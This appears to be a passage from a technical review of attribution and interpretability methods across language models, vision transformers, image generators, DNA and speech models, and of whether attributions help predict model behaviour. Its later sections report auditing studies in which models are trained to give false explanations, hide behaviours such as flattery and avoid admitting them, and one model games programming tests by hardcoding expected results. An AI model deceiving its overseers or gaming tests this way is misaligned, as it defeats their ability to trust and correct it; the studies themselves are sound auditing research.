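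Transcoders can also be trained to match the model's final predictions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses transcoders trained to minimise KL divergence as a fairer comparison for a method that works on the model's weights. It evaluates them in three set-ups: replacing one MLP at a time, replacing all MLPs while giving each transcoder the original model's activations, and replacing all MLPs while letting errors accumulate. Transcoders that reproduced each MLP exactly would do about equally well in all three. Large differences would suggest that the transcoders depend on conditions specific to one set-up, for example because they compensate for one another's errors.

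*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) applies Jacobian matching to transcoders. In its example, the original network returns the absolute value of each input separately. A transcoder normally learns the same computation, with one feature for each input and sign. But when the training data repeatedly contained the point p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), the transcoder added a feature that recognised p as a whole and produced the entire answer. The transcoder then needs one feature for p instead of three, but the original network treats p like any other input.

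The slopes reveal the difference. In the original network, raising the first input at p changes only the first output. With the memorised feature, it changes the first three. Olah therefore added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians, estimated with random vectors v:

E‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

This removed the memorised feature, although some of the remaining features stayed slightly distorted.

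Olah warns that a transcoder could satisfy the penalty without becoming faithful. The feature ReLU(100x − 99.99), for example, has a slope of 100 at x = 1 but an activation of only 0.01. Such features could supply the required slopes while adding almost nothing to the output or, under some sparsity penalties, to the loss. Olah also doubts that a perfect match is desirable. If a model spreads each concept over ten neurons that also represent other concepts, the MLP's Jacobian will contain weak responses that are side effects of this sharing, and a good explanation should leave them out. The experiment covers only the toy network, and Olah describes the results as very preliminary.

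The limit on how many directions a transcoder can cover suggests changing its structure instead. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, replace each feature with a small matrix that switches on for certain inputs:

f(x) = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) · U_t V_t x

Here φ(e_t · x − b_t) determines whether and how strongly transform t is active, and U_t V_t is the matrix it applies. Each matrix can cover up to 512 directions, compared with one for a transcoder feature. In the 18-layer model, these mixtures matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders with the same number of active units, and the transcoders' match seemed to get worse as they grew. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) takes a similar approach without limiting the number of directions per transform, and reports a better balance of sparsity and accuracy than transcoders.

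Counting active units favours the mixtures, because one matrix with 512 directions counts the same as one feature but is much harder to understand. Lindsey and colleagues could usually tell which inputs activated a transform, such as Spanish text, but found it harder to work out what the transform did.

*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a method that analyzes the original MLP instead of a copy. It trains one SAE on the MLP's input and another on its output, and measures the slopes of the output features with respect to the input features. Training pushes most of these slopes towards zero, so that each output feature depends on few input features. The slopes still describe only the effects of small changes, and both SAEs still have reconstruction errors.

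Shabalin and Piotrowski started each transcoder feature at a neuron's input direction instead of a random one. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, this raised the share of features whose encoders resembled a neuron's from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. Most of these features still failed the stricter test for neuron features, which requires both the encoder and decoder to match the same neuron closely.

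## Images, image generators, DNA and other kinds of data

Gradient methods assume that a feature can change slightly and that some value can represent its absence. The first assumption suits pixels, because a photograph with one slightly brighter pixel is still a photograph, but it doesn't suit DNA, because no position in a strand can be 0.9 of one base and 0.1 of another. Some methods also make assumptions about the network's architecture, and these can fail even on ordinary photographs.

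### Vision transformers

Researchers designed many attribution methods for convolutional networks, where each position in a late layer mostly reflects the matching part of the image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches that exchange information through attention, so a late position can contain information from anywhere in the image. For both architectures, researchers usually represent missing input with the same substitutes, such as black or blurred pixels.

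In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight pretrained classifiers, using the same 1,000 photographs. To measure stability, they made three small random changes to each photograph and recorded the largest change in the attribution map, called max-sensitivity. The table gives the average max-sensitivity for some of the methods and networks. Lower values mean more stable maps.

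| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.24 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| VarGrad | 0.61 | 16.41 | 73.49 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 1.70 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.19 | 17.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 1.68 |

Grad-CAM++ was very unstable on ViT-B/16, where every patch attends to every other. It was stable on the convolutional ResNet-50 and on Swin-B, where patches attend only within windows. VarGrad, which takes the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image, was extremely unstable on Swin-B but not on PVT-v2, where patches attend to a condensed version of the image.

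These averages come from a single random seed, and Nishankar and colleagues warn that a few images dominate the largest averages. When they tested Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 again with 100 images, its mean sensitivity was 18.1, but the median was 2.0 and the worst image scored 523. Grad-CAM had a mean of 0.27 and a median of 0.24, so Grad-CAM++ was 67 times as sensitive by the mean but about eight times as sensitive by the median. Grad-CAM's mean in the first test, which used different code, was 1.94.

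They attribute the instability of Grad-CAM++ to a division in its formula. It gives each position in a channel the weight

α = D₂ / (2D₂ + S·D₃)

where D₂ and D₃ are the second and third derivatives of the class score with respect to the activation there, and S is the sum of the channel's activations. If D₂ is 1, a change in S·D₃ from −1.9 to −1.99 raises the weight from 10 to 100. Nishankar and colleagues argue that attention between all patches makes such near-cancellations more common. The pattern across networks fits this account, but they did not measure the denominators.

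To explain VarGrad's results on Swin-B, the paper hypothesizes that noise might push patches near the edge of a window into a neighboring one. This seems unlikely, because noise changes a patch's pixel values but not its position, which determines its window.

Grad-CAM located objects poorly on EfficientViT, which uses a form of attention that needs less compute and has no softmax. The map's highest point fell inside a box around the object in 98% of photographs for ResNet-50 but only 55% for EfficientViT-B2, slightly less than for a random point. The boxes covered 59% of the image on average, so even the high scores are less impressive than they look. On Swin-B, the highest point was always inside the box, but only 51% of the map's total attribution fell on the object itself. For EfficientViT-B2 the figure was 27%, compared with 18% for a random map.

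A map that misses the object may still be faithful to the network. If a position in a late layer of EfficientViT contains information from the whole image, Grad-CAM may correctly identify that position as important but mislead people who read it as a location in the photograph. In support of this explanation, Nishankar and colleagues found that the strength of EfficientViT's late features varied about half as much across positions as Swin's did.

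The benchmark's direct test of faithfulness did not distinguish between the methods. The test removed 20 random sets of 224 features from each image and correlated each set's total attribution with the resulting change in output. The scores for individual images had a standard deviation of about 0.23, which is what 20 pairs of unrelated numbers would give. Each set covers less than half a percent of the image, so removing it may change the output too little for the test to detect anything.

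Rankings of the methods by localization also differed considerably between networks, with an average rank correlation of 0.35. Architecture may not explain all of this variation, because the networks also range in size from about 9 to 88 million parameters.

*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to adapt attribution to transformers. It starts from TransMM, which multiplies attention weights by their gradients, then strengthens or weakens the attention to each patch according to which SAE features are active there and how they affect the class score. On chest X-rays, endoscopy images and ordinary photographs, the method improved results on a deletion test by 1.8% to 10.8% and never did worse than TransMM on any of the three faithfulness measures.

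### Transcoders in vision transformers

*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classifies an image by comparing the final vector of the class token with the names of the classes. The class token is an extra position that collects information from the image patches. The table shows the percentage accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/32 version after transcoders replaced its MLPs.

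| Replacement | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65 | 80.42 |
| Class token, all layers | 61.74 | 80.86 |
| All tokens, last five layers | 62.08 | 80.44 |
| Patches, all layers | 51.12 | 68.74 |
| All tokens, all layers | 51.12 | 68.90 |
| All tokens, all layers, ordinary transcoders | 53.89 | 70.10 |

Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that class-token replacement works because the class token draws on many layers, so an error in one layer matters less. A simpler explanation is that the original MLPs still process all 49 patches, and the class token gets its information about the image from those patches.

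Replacing the MLPs with transcoders for every patch lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points, although the transcoders accounted for about 90% of the variance in the MLPs' outputs. As in language models, errors in early layers change the inputs to later ones. Accuracy fell less in ViT-B/16, which uses smaller patches. On ImageNet-100, it went from 84.34% to 80.94% with the same type of transcoder and to 83.12% with JumpReLU. Cross-layer transcoders were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones when they replaced the MLPs for every patch.

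The cross-layer version has the advantage of dividing a layer's output among the earlier layers that supplied the features. Chatzoudis and colleagues score each layer by its share of the reconstructed output. When they removed the highest-scoring contribution to the final MLP's output, accuracy on ImageNet-100 fell from 80.54% to 74.94%. Keeping only the top four contributions preserved accuracy. On CIFAR-100, however, keeping only the top four lowered accuracy from 61.31% to 59.96%, almost as much as removing the top one did.

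This is weak evidence that the scores are faithful. A layer gets a high score when its contribution makes up much of the output, so removing that contribution necessarily changes the output a lot. The test also evaluates attribution within the transcoder, which may differ from attribution within the original network because cross-layer features can skip intermediate steps.

### Image generators

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each of several steps, using each step's output as the next step's input. Researchers can explain a classifier's logit, but an image generator produces a whole picture, so they have to choose what to explain and at which step.

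In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) explain the activation of a single transcoder feature at one position and one generation step, such as a feature for cat eyes in one patch. They studied FLUX.1[schnell], an open-weight generator that makes an image in four steps. Its early blocks process the prompt and the image in separate streams, which exchange information through attention. The researchers trained one transcoder per stream for each of the first 16 blocks and built attribution graphs much as Ameisen and colleagues did for language models.

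The transcoders also receive the step number, because an MLP's inputs change as the noise disappears. Without it, the text-stream transcoder in one layer had about twice the error, and the one in another layer needed 3.5 to 5.3 times as many active features for a similar error.

Mazur and colleagues replaced all 32 MLPs in these blocks and generated images from 512 prompts. The final latents, the compressed form of the images, had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the original model's latents. In the ten examples they show, the images kept their composition, but textures and small objects changed. The other 41 blocks, most of the network, kept their original MLPs.

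The graphs explain text features better than image features. Transcoder features accounted for 84% of the activation of text-stream targets, after subtracting a constant, but only 46% for image-stream targets, where error terms made up another 30%. Mazur and colleagues also removed features from the original generator and compared the effects on other features with the graphs' predictions. On 30 targets, the rank correlation was 0.66 to 0.69, depending on graph size. The comparison used absolute values, so it did not test whether the graphs predict the direction of an effect.

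Over the four steps, the text stream's share of attribution for image features fell from 89.9% to 5.4%. Each graph takes the partly denoised image as given, so anything the prompt contributed in earlier steps counts as influence from the image. The low final share therefore doesn't show that the prompt has little effect on the finished picture.

An intervention confirmed that the prompt's direct influence fades. Suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, but doing so in the last two steps did not remove it from any of 36 images. The shift was similar in FLUX.1[dev], a related model, but much smaller in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, where the text stream still supplied 36% of the attribution at the last step.

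The graphs were also somewhat useful for correcting errors. When prompted for a white stop sign, FLUX often produces a red one. On eight prompts of this kind, it produced the requested colour in 36.2% of images. Suppressing one feature for red raised this to 56.2%, and also suppressing three text features chosen from the graph raised it to 82.1%. A simpler method, choosing three features that are often active together with the red one, reached 76.7%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Suppressing the graph's features destroyed the object in 13.8% of images, compared with 21.7% for the simpler method. Both interventions multiplied the features' activations by −80, so they show that the features can control the colour but are weaker evidence of how the generator normally determines it.

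### DNA and other one-hot inputs

Networks that read DNA usually represent each position by four numbers, one for each of the bases A, C, G and T. In this format, called one-hot encoding, the number for the base that is present is 1 and the others are 0, so the four always add up to 1. The slope for G describes how the network's output would change if the number for G rose slightly while the others stayed the same, but then the total would exceed 1, which never happens with a real sequence.

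Training therefore leaves part of the gradient undetermined. Suppose one network computes 3x_G at some position and another computes

3x_G + 5(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T − 1)

The added term is zero for every real sequence, so the two networks give the same output on all of them. But their slopes for A, C, G and T are (0, 0, 3, 0) and (5, 5, 8, 5), and only the second network's saliency map gives high scores to the absent bases.

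Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove this part by subtracting the average of the four slopes from each:

G_corrected = G − (G_A + G_C + G_G + G_T)/4

Both networks then have the slopes (−0.75, −0.75, 2.25, −0.75). The corrected score of the base present also estimates, to first order, how much the output would fall if an even mixture of the four bases replaced that base. The correction doesn't change the estimated effect of mutating one base into another, because that effect is the difference between two slopes.

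In the networks they tested, the gradient pointed more than 60 degrees away from the possible inputs at about 5% to 15% of positions, and more than 30 degrees away at 20% to 40%. They tested the correction on artificial sequences of 200 bases containing known motifs, short patterns that determined the class. Across four types of network, each trained 50 times, the correction consistently brought the maps closer to the true motifs. On real data, where nobody knows the correct map, they judged by eye that the motifs usually looked cleaner.

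The correction assumes that every base can occur at every position. *Representable but Unlearned* (2026) gives a counterexample from a dataset of 30,483 short RNA sequences that all have G at the fourth position. A network's response to A at that position therefore never affects its output on the data. If the network computes θx_A there, the corrected slope for A is ¾θ, but the data do not determine θ. Subtracting the average corrects for the rule that the four numbers at each position add up to 1, but not for bases missing from the data.

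The absence of a DNA base is also hard to define. A vector of four zeros is not a base, and deleting a base shifts the rest of the sequence. Majdandzic and colleagues used zeros as the baseline for integrated gradients, so every point on the path except the real sequence was an impossible input. The correction changes the direction of the gradients but still uses gradients measured at those points. *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, which studies networks that predict how cells splice RNA, compares using a baseline to how people explain the difference between two cases by citing what is present in only one. By that reasoning, another real sequence would be a more natural baseline than zeros.

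A common alternative, in silico saturation mutagenesis, doesn't use gradients. The review *Big data and deep learning for RNA biology* describes it as changing each position to every possible alternative and running the network on each result. A sequence of 200 bases has 600 such mutants, all of them possible sequences. But single mutations can miss interactions, and *Visualizing complex feature interactions and feature sharing in genomic deep neural networks* points out that the number of combinations grows very quickly. The same sequence has 179,100 double mutants.

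### Speech

A one-second recording at the usual rate for speech models contains 16,000 numbers. Changing one slightly gives a valid recording but usually has a tiny effect, and neighbouring values contain much the same information. Silence is the obvious baseline, but a pause can carry meaning.

*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether networks trained in the same way receive the same attributions. The researchers fine-tuned the speech model wav2vec2 with nine random seeds for each of three tasks: recognising a speaker's gender, identifying the speaker, and understanding a spoken command. The networks' average accuracy was at least 99%. For each pair of networks, the researchers measured the overlap between the top 20% of features, which would be about 20% for unrelated attributions.

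Integrated gradients was generally the most consistent method, but its overlap stayed below 50% on most tasks. Averaging the scores within each word did not help. Silencing whole words and measuring the change in output gave much higher overlap, but only for spoken commands, where the answer depends on particular words. For the gender and speaker tasks, no method was consistently reliable.

Shen and colleagues assume that equally accurate networks fine-tuned from the same starting point use similar features. That may be wrong, particularly for recognising speakers, because a voice is recognisable throughout a recording and different networks could rely on different parts of it. Low overlap would then reflect real differences between the networks. Silencing the same parts of a recording for both networks in each pair and comparing the effects would help to test this.

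### Shared and specific failures

Attributions are noisy for every kind of input, but the causes differ, so a fix for one kind may not work for another. Mehrpanah and colleagues trace much of the noise in image gradients to the networks' ReLUs, and smoother activations reduce it. In DNA, part of the noise comes from the one-hot encoding, and subtracting an average removes that part exactly. Shen and colleagues think the likely problem in speech is that each of many redundant values has a small, noisy effect, which makes whole words a better unit when the task depends on words.

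Slopes towards inputs that never occur are a problem for both images and DNA. For DNA, the one-hot rule gives one such direction exactly, so a single subtraction removes the slope along it. For images, researchers have to estimate which directions are realistic, which takes far more computation.

Transcoders have similar weaknesses in language models, vision transformers and image generators. Their errors accumulate over layers, and they don't explain attention because they copy only the MLPs. Language models and image generators also share the problem that influence can pass through earlier output. This problem doesn't arise in a classifier that predicts in a single pass, because it has no earlier output.

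Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT is more specific, because Grad-CAM assumes that positions in a late layer correspond to places in the image. Plain gradients don't make this assumption, and on the same network 38% of their attribution fell on the object, compared with 27% for Grad-CAM.

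## Whether attributions help predict a model's behaviour

People can learn a lot about a model by running it on a few inputs or asking it to explain itself. An attribution helps them predict the model's behaviour only if it adds to this. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) argues that many tests of interpretability tools don't check whether it does. A tool may seem to reveal a hidden behaviour that a simple question would also have revealed, a problem the paper calls the "elicitation confounder".

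They prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let D be a set of inputs with the model's answers, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, and Y the model's answer to a new input X. Access to W can raise the accuracy of the best possible predictor of Y by at most

√(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the conditional mutual information, the amount that W reveals about Y beyond what D, V and X already show. If I is 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If the explanation states the model's whole rule, I is zero and the tool can add nothing.

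The limit applies only to ideal predictors. A real person or language model may miss a pattern in the examples, so a tool that points it out can help even if it contains no new information.

### 720 models with hidden rules

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, to answer yes or no according to a hidden decision tree. Each input describes a car, a film or a request to an AI system using ten named fields, five binary and five numeric. Each tree tests one to four of these fields. The simplest trees encode rules such as "recommend the car if it is used".

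A third of the models learned only to give the answer. Another third also learned to state the true reason, and the rest learned to state a false one that cites fields the rule doesn't use. For example, a model whose answer depends on whether logging is off might give the user's access to tools as its reason.

For each model, GPT-5.1 received ten inputs with the model's answers and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied that rule to 90 other inputs. In most versions of the test, GPT-5.1 also received the output of one tool for the same ten inputs.

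The gradient tool computes the gradient of the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit with respect to each token's embedding. It scores each field by adding up the lengths of its tokens' gradients. The lengths are never negative, so the score doesn't show which answer a field favours. RelP scores the fields with its altered backward pass.

The table shows prediction accuracy in percent. The last column gives the F1 score for identifying the fields in the rule when the models had learned no explanation. F1 combines the share of named fields that are in the rule with the share of the rule's fields that are named.

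| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation | Fields (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| SAE features ranked by gradient | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
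| Attribution graph | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| Tree search without a language model | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 |

Asking the models worked best when they had learned true explanations. When they had learned false ones, asking gave worse predictions than the examples alone, but gradients and RelP still helped. SAE features, attribution graphs and the logit lens, which converts intermediate activations directly into token predictions, gave no reliable gain in any setting.

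RelP raised the score for identifying fields by 16.8 points but accuracy by only 4.7. A tree that tests four fields has 15 decision points, many with their own numeric thresholds, so knowing the right fields isn't enough to predict accurately. For these trees, RelP raised the field score by 22.7 points and accuracy by 3.6. The tools helped more when examples were scarce. With three examples instead of ten, RelP's lead in accuracy grew to about 10 points.

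The tree search in the last row makes the accuracy gains look less impressive. This program samples 200,000 decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples, and predicts the output for each new input by a vote among them. It has no access to the model's internals, yet it came within a point of plain gradients without explanations and within 0.2 points of RelP with false explanations. Some of the gain from gradients may therefore come from helping GPT-5.1 make better use of the examples. But the program had an advantage because it considered only decision trees and the rule was one, and RelP was still much better at identifying the fields.

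The gains also varied with how the inputs were written. In the main experiment, the models trained on about 1,000 different sentence templates and were tested on a new one. In this setup, RelP beat the examples alone by 6.3 points on the car task, and plain gradients beat them by 2.4. When training and testing used the same sentence format, the leads shrank to 2.2 and 0.5. When both used a list of fields and values, RelP led by 5.2 and plain gradients by 6.3, so RelP was not always better.

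Zhong and colleagues also had a coding agent spend about 25 hours improving the method. The best of its 78 attempts raised accuracy on the car task from 80.7% with RelP to 82.7%. The agent tried SAE features, attention weights and hidden states, but found no new source of useful information.

### What the input contains and what the decision uses

To find out why most tools failed, Zhong and colleagues took the five two-valued fields in the car task and split the variation in each tool's scores into parts explained by which field was scored, the field's value, and whether the rule used the field.

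| Tool | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradient | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

They conclude that gradients track what the decision uses, while most other tools track what the input contains. For example, an SAE feature for a car's condition can be active whenever the text mentions condition, even if the model's rule ignores it. If the rule ignores a field, the gradient of the decision with respect to that field should be small, because changing it doesn't change the answer.

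This explanation is plausible, but the results don't divide neatly into gradient and non-gradient methods. The SAE tool in the table used gradients to rank its features, and attribution graphs also rely on gradients. The successful tools assigned scores directly to the named fields, whereas the others reported features with automatically written descriptions, which GPT-5.1 had to connect to the fields.

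The analysis of SAE scores also depended on these descriptions, because it counted only features whose descriptions mentioned a field. The descriptions of the gradient-ranked features almost never did. The analysis could therefore have missed features that reflected the rule but were poorly described.

Zhong and colleagues used SAEs and transcoders trained on the original Gemma model and did not retrain them after fine-tuning. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data, which might have kept the models closer to the original, didn't help these tools. The task also suited input gradients unusually well, since each field corresponded to a few tokens. Other behaviours, such as becoming more flattering as a conversation continues, have no such field to score. The ten inputs were random, whereas an investigator could choose inputs that test a suspected rule.

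### How the test models were trained

Fine-tuning can damage a model in ways that affect interpretability tools. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined the 80 Pando models that had learned the car task without explanations. These models retained about 86% of the original model's chat-quality score, and a language model could often distinguish their written reasoning from the original's. The researchers also trained new models on the same rules with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and these stayed closer to the original.

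Wang and colleagues then tested nine methods on both sets of models. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. After accounting for tree depth, changes in four measures of model quality explained 25% of the variation in how much accuracy changed for the logit lens, 14% for RelP and 1% for plain gradients. The RelP result was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The logit lens may therefore have done badly in Pando partly because fine-tuning had damaged the models. But these correlations don't show that the methods would rank differently on better models.

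The rules were also simpler than they looked. Half of the 20 two-field rules that Wang and colleagues examined gave the same answers as a one-field rule, because some splits led to the same answer on both sides. Even for four-field trees, the best one-field rule, chosen with hindsight, matched 70.5% of answers on average. RelP averaged 60.8% at that depth across the three tasks, so GPT-5.1 often wrote rules that did worse than the best one-field rule.

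Individual results were noisy too. When Wang and colleagues ran the RelP test five times on one model with a three-field rule, GPT-5.1 wrote a different rule nearly every time, and accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. Zhong and colleagues' averages over 240 models per setting smooth out much of this noise, but a single run on a single model is weak evidence of how useful a tool is.

### Attribution scores for SAE features

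In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found much weaker results for gradients when they scored SAE features instead of input fields. They trained small classifiers on the SAE features in one layer of GPT-2 Small to predict whether a film review was positive. They scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input, measured from an average baseline. To test the scores, they increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and measured how much the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful" changed.

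For a classifier with one hidden layer, the three methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. When the researchers accounted for the direction of the effects, the correlations with those effects were slightly negative and not statistically significant. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is faithful.

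The experiment is weaker evidence against gradients, because the scores explain the classifier while the interventions change GPT-2. A feature can help a classifier recognise positive reviews even if GPT-2 doesn't use it to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". The results for a second, linear classifier support this explanation. All three methods describe a linear classifier exactly, yet the correlation between their scores and the size of the effects in GPT-2 was still only 0.26. Differentiating GPT-2's logit difference, as attribution patching does, would be a fairer test of gradients.

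Averaging may explain much of the failure to predict the direction of effects. In the linear case, a feature's score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its activation and the baseline. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the signed scores over 2,000 reviews, using a baseline computed from 100 other reviews in the same dataset. A feature's average activation should be nearly equal in the two sets, so the sign of its average score depends largely on chance. If a feature has a weight of 2 and average activations of 0.50 in the reviews and 0.52 in the baseline, its average score is −0.04, even though increasing the feature raises the classifier's output. Using the weights alone avoids this problem, and they correlated with the signed effects at 0.41.

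Scoring each review separately also predicted direction better than the averaged scores did. Among features active in a review, the mean correlation for the linear classifier was −0.31 for the averaged scores and 0.14 for the separate scores, which is still weak.

Xie and Al-Moubayed then edited sentences to change their sentiment and checked whether the scores identified the features whose activations had changed. The scores ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time when the edit added a positive or negative clause, but 52% of the time, about chance, when it deleted the only sentiment word. They suggest that a deletion causes small changes in many features. Another possibility is that features for the deleted word are no longer active in the edited sentence, so they contribute little there.

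Attributions can still help researchers choose which features to test. OpenAI compared 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers to the same prompts and selected the 100 SAE features whose attributions differed most. Many seemed related to misalignment, with associations such as "fraudulent" and "hacker". The researchers then separately measured the features' causal links to misaligned behaviour.

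### Searching for unknown behaviours

In Pando, GPT-5.1 knew which kind of decision it had to explain, but an auditor looking for hidden behaviours may not know what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for one country's interests, and to avoid admitting it. It measured how often an AI investigator identified the behaviour with different tools.

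AuditBench provides no direct evidence about gradient attribution because none of its 13 tool configurations used it. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the target to continue. Tools that used the target's activations, including SAEs and the logit lens, did worse than the best prompting tools. The activation-based tools helped on some models but lowered success on those most strongly trained not to confess.

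Sheshadri and colleagues also found that useful evidence often didn't lead to the right answer. One model cheated on programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results. Its SAE features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. An investigator using gradient attributions could fail in the same way. Gradient attributions also require an input that triggers the behaviour, and finding one may be the hardest part of an audit.

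Wang and colleagues ran a similar audit on 163 models trained to give medical answers biased by a patient's race, gender or age. One of their tools, the Jacobian lens, uses a network's average slopes between layers to translate activations into words. It helped the investigator find racial bias, as did SAE features and steering, but how much such tools helped depended on which bias the model had.

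### Whether attributions help people

Little direct evidence shows that attribution maps help people make better decisions. In 2020, Hase and Bansal tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's outputs and found only occasional benefits. Ziegler and colleagues reported a more practical success in 2022, using token attributions to help people find changes in wording that fooled a text classifier, though the process took a lot of human effort.

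Machine-learning researchers rarely run such tests. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three major conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. The survey left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 71% of whom had used feature attribution. About 44% said explanations had helped significantly in a recent project, and another 32% said they had helped moderately. But 44% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and 24% had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. People may find a map helpful because it confirms what they already believe, so the reports of helpfulness don't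 show that respondents made better decisions.

A stronger study would compare people who see only a model's inputs and outputs with people who also see its attributions, as Pando did with GPT-5.1. A third group could see random attributions presented as real, to test whether any improvement comes from the attributions or from people taking more care when given an explanation.
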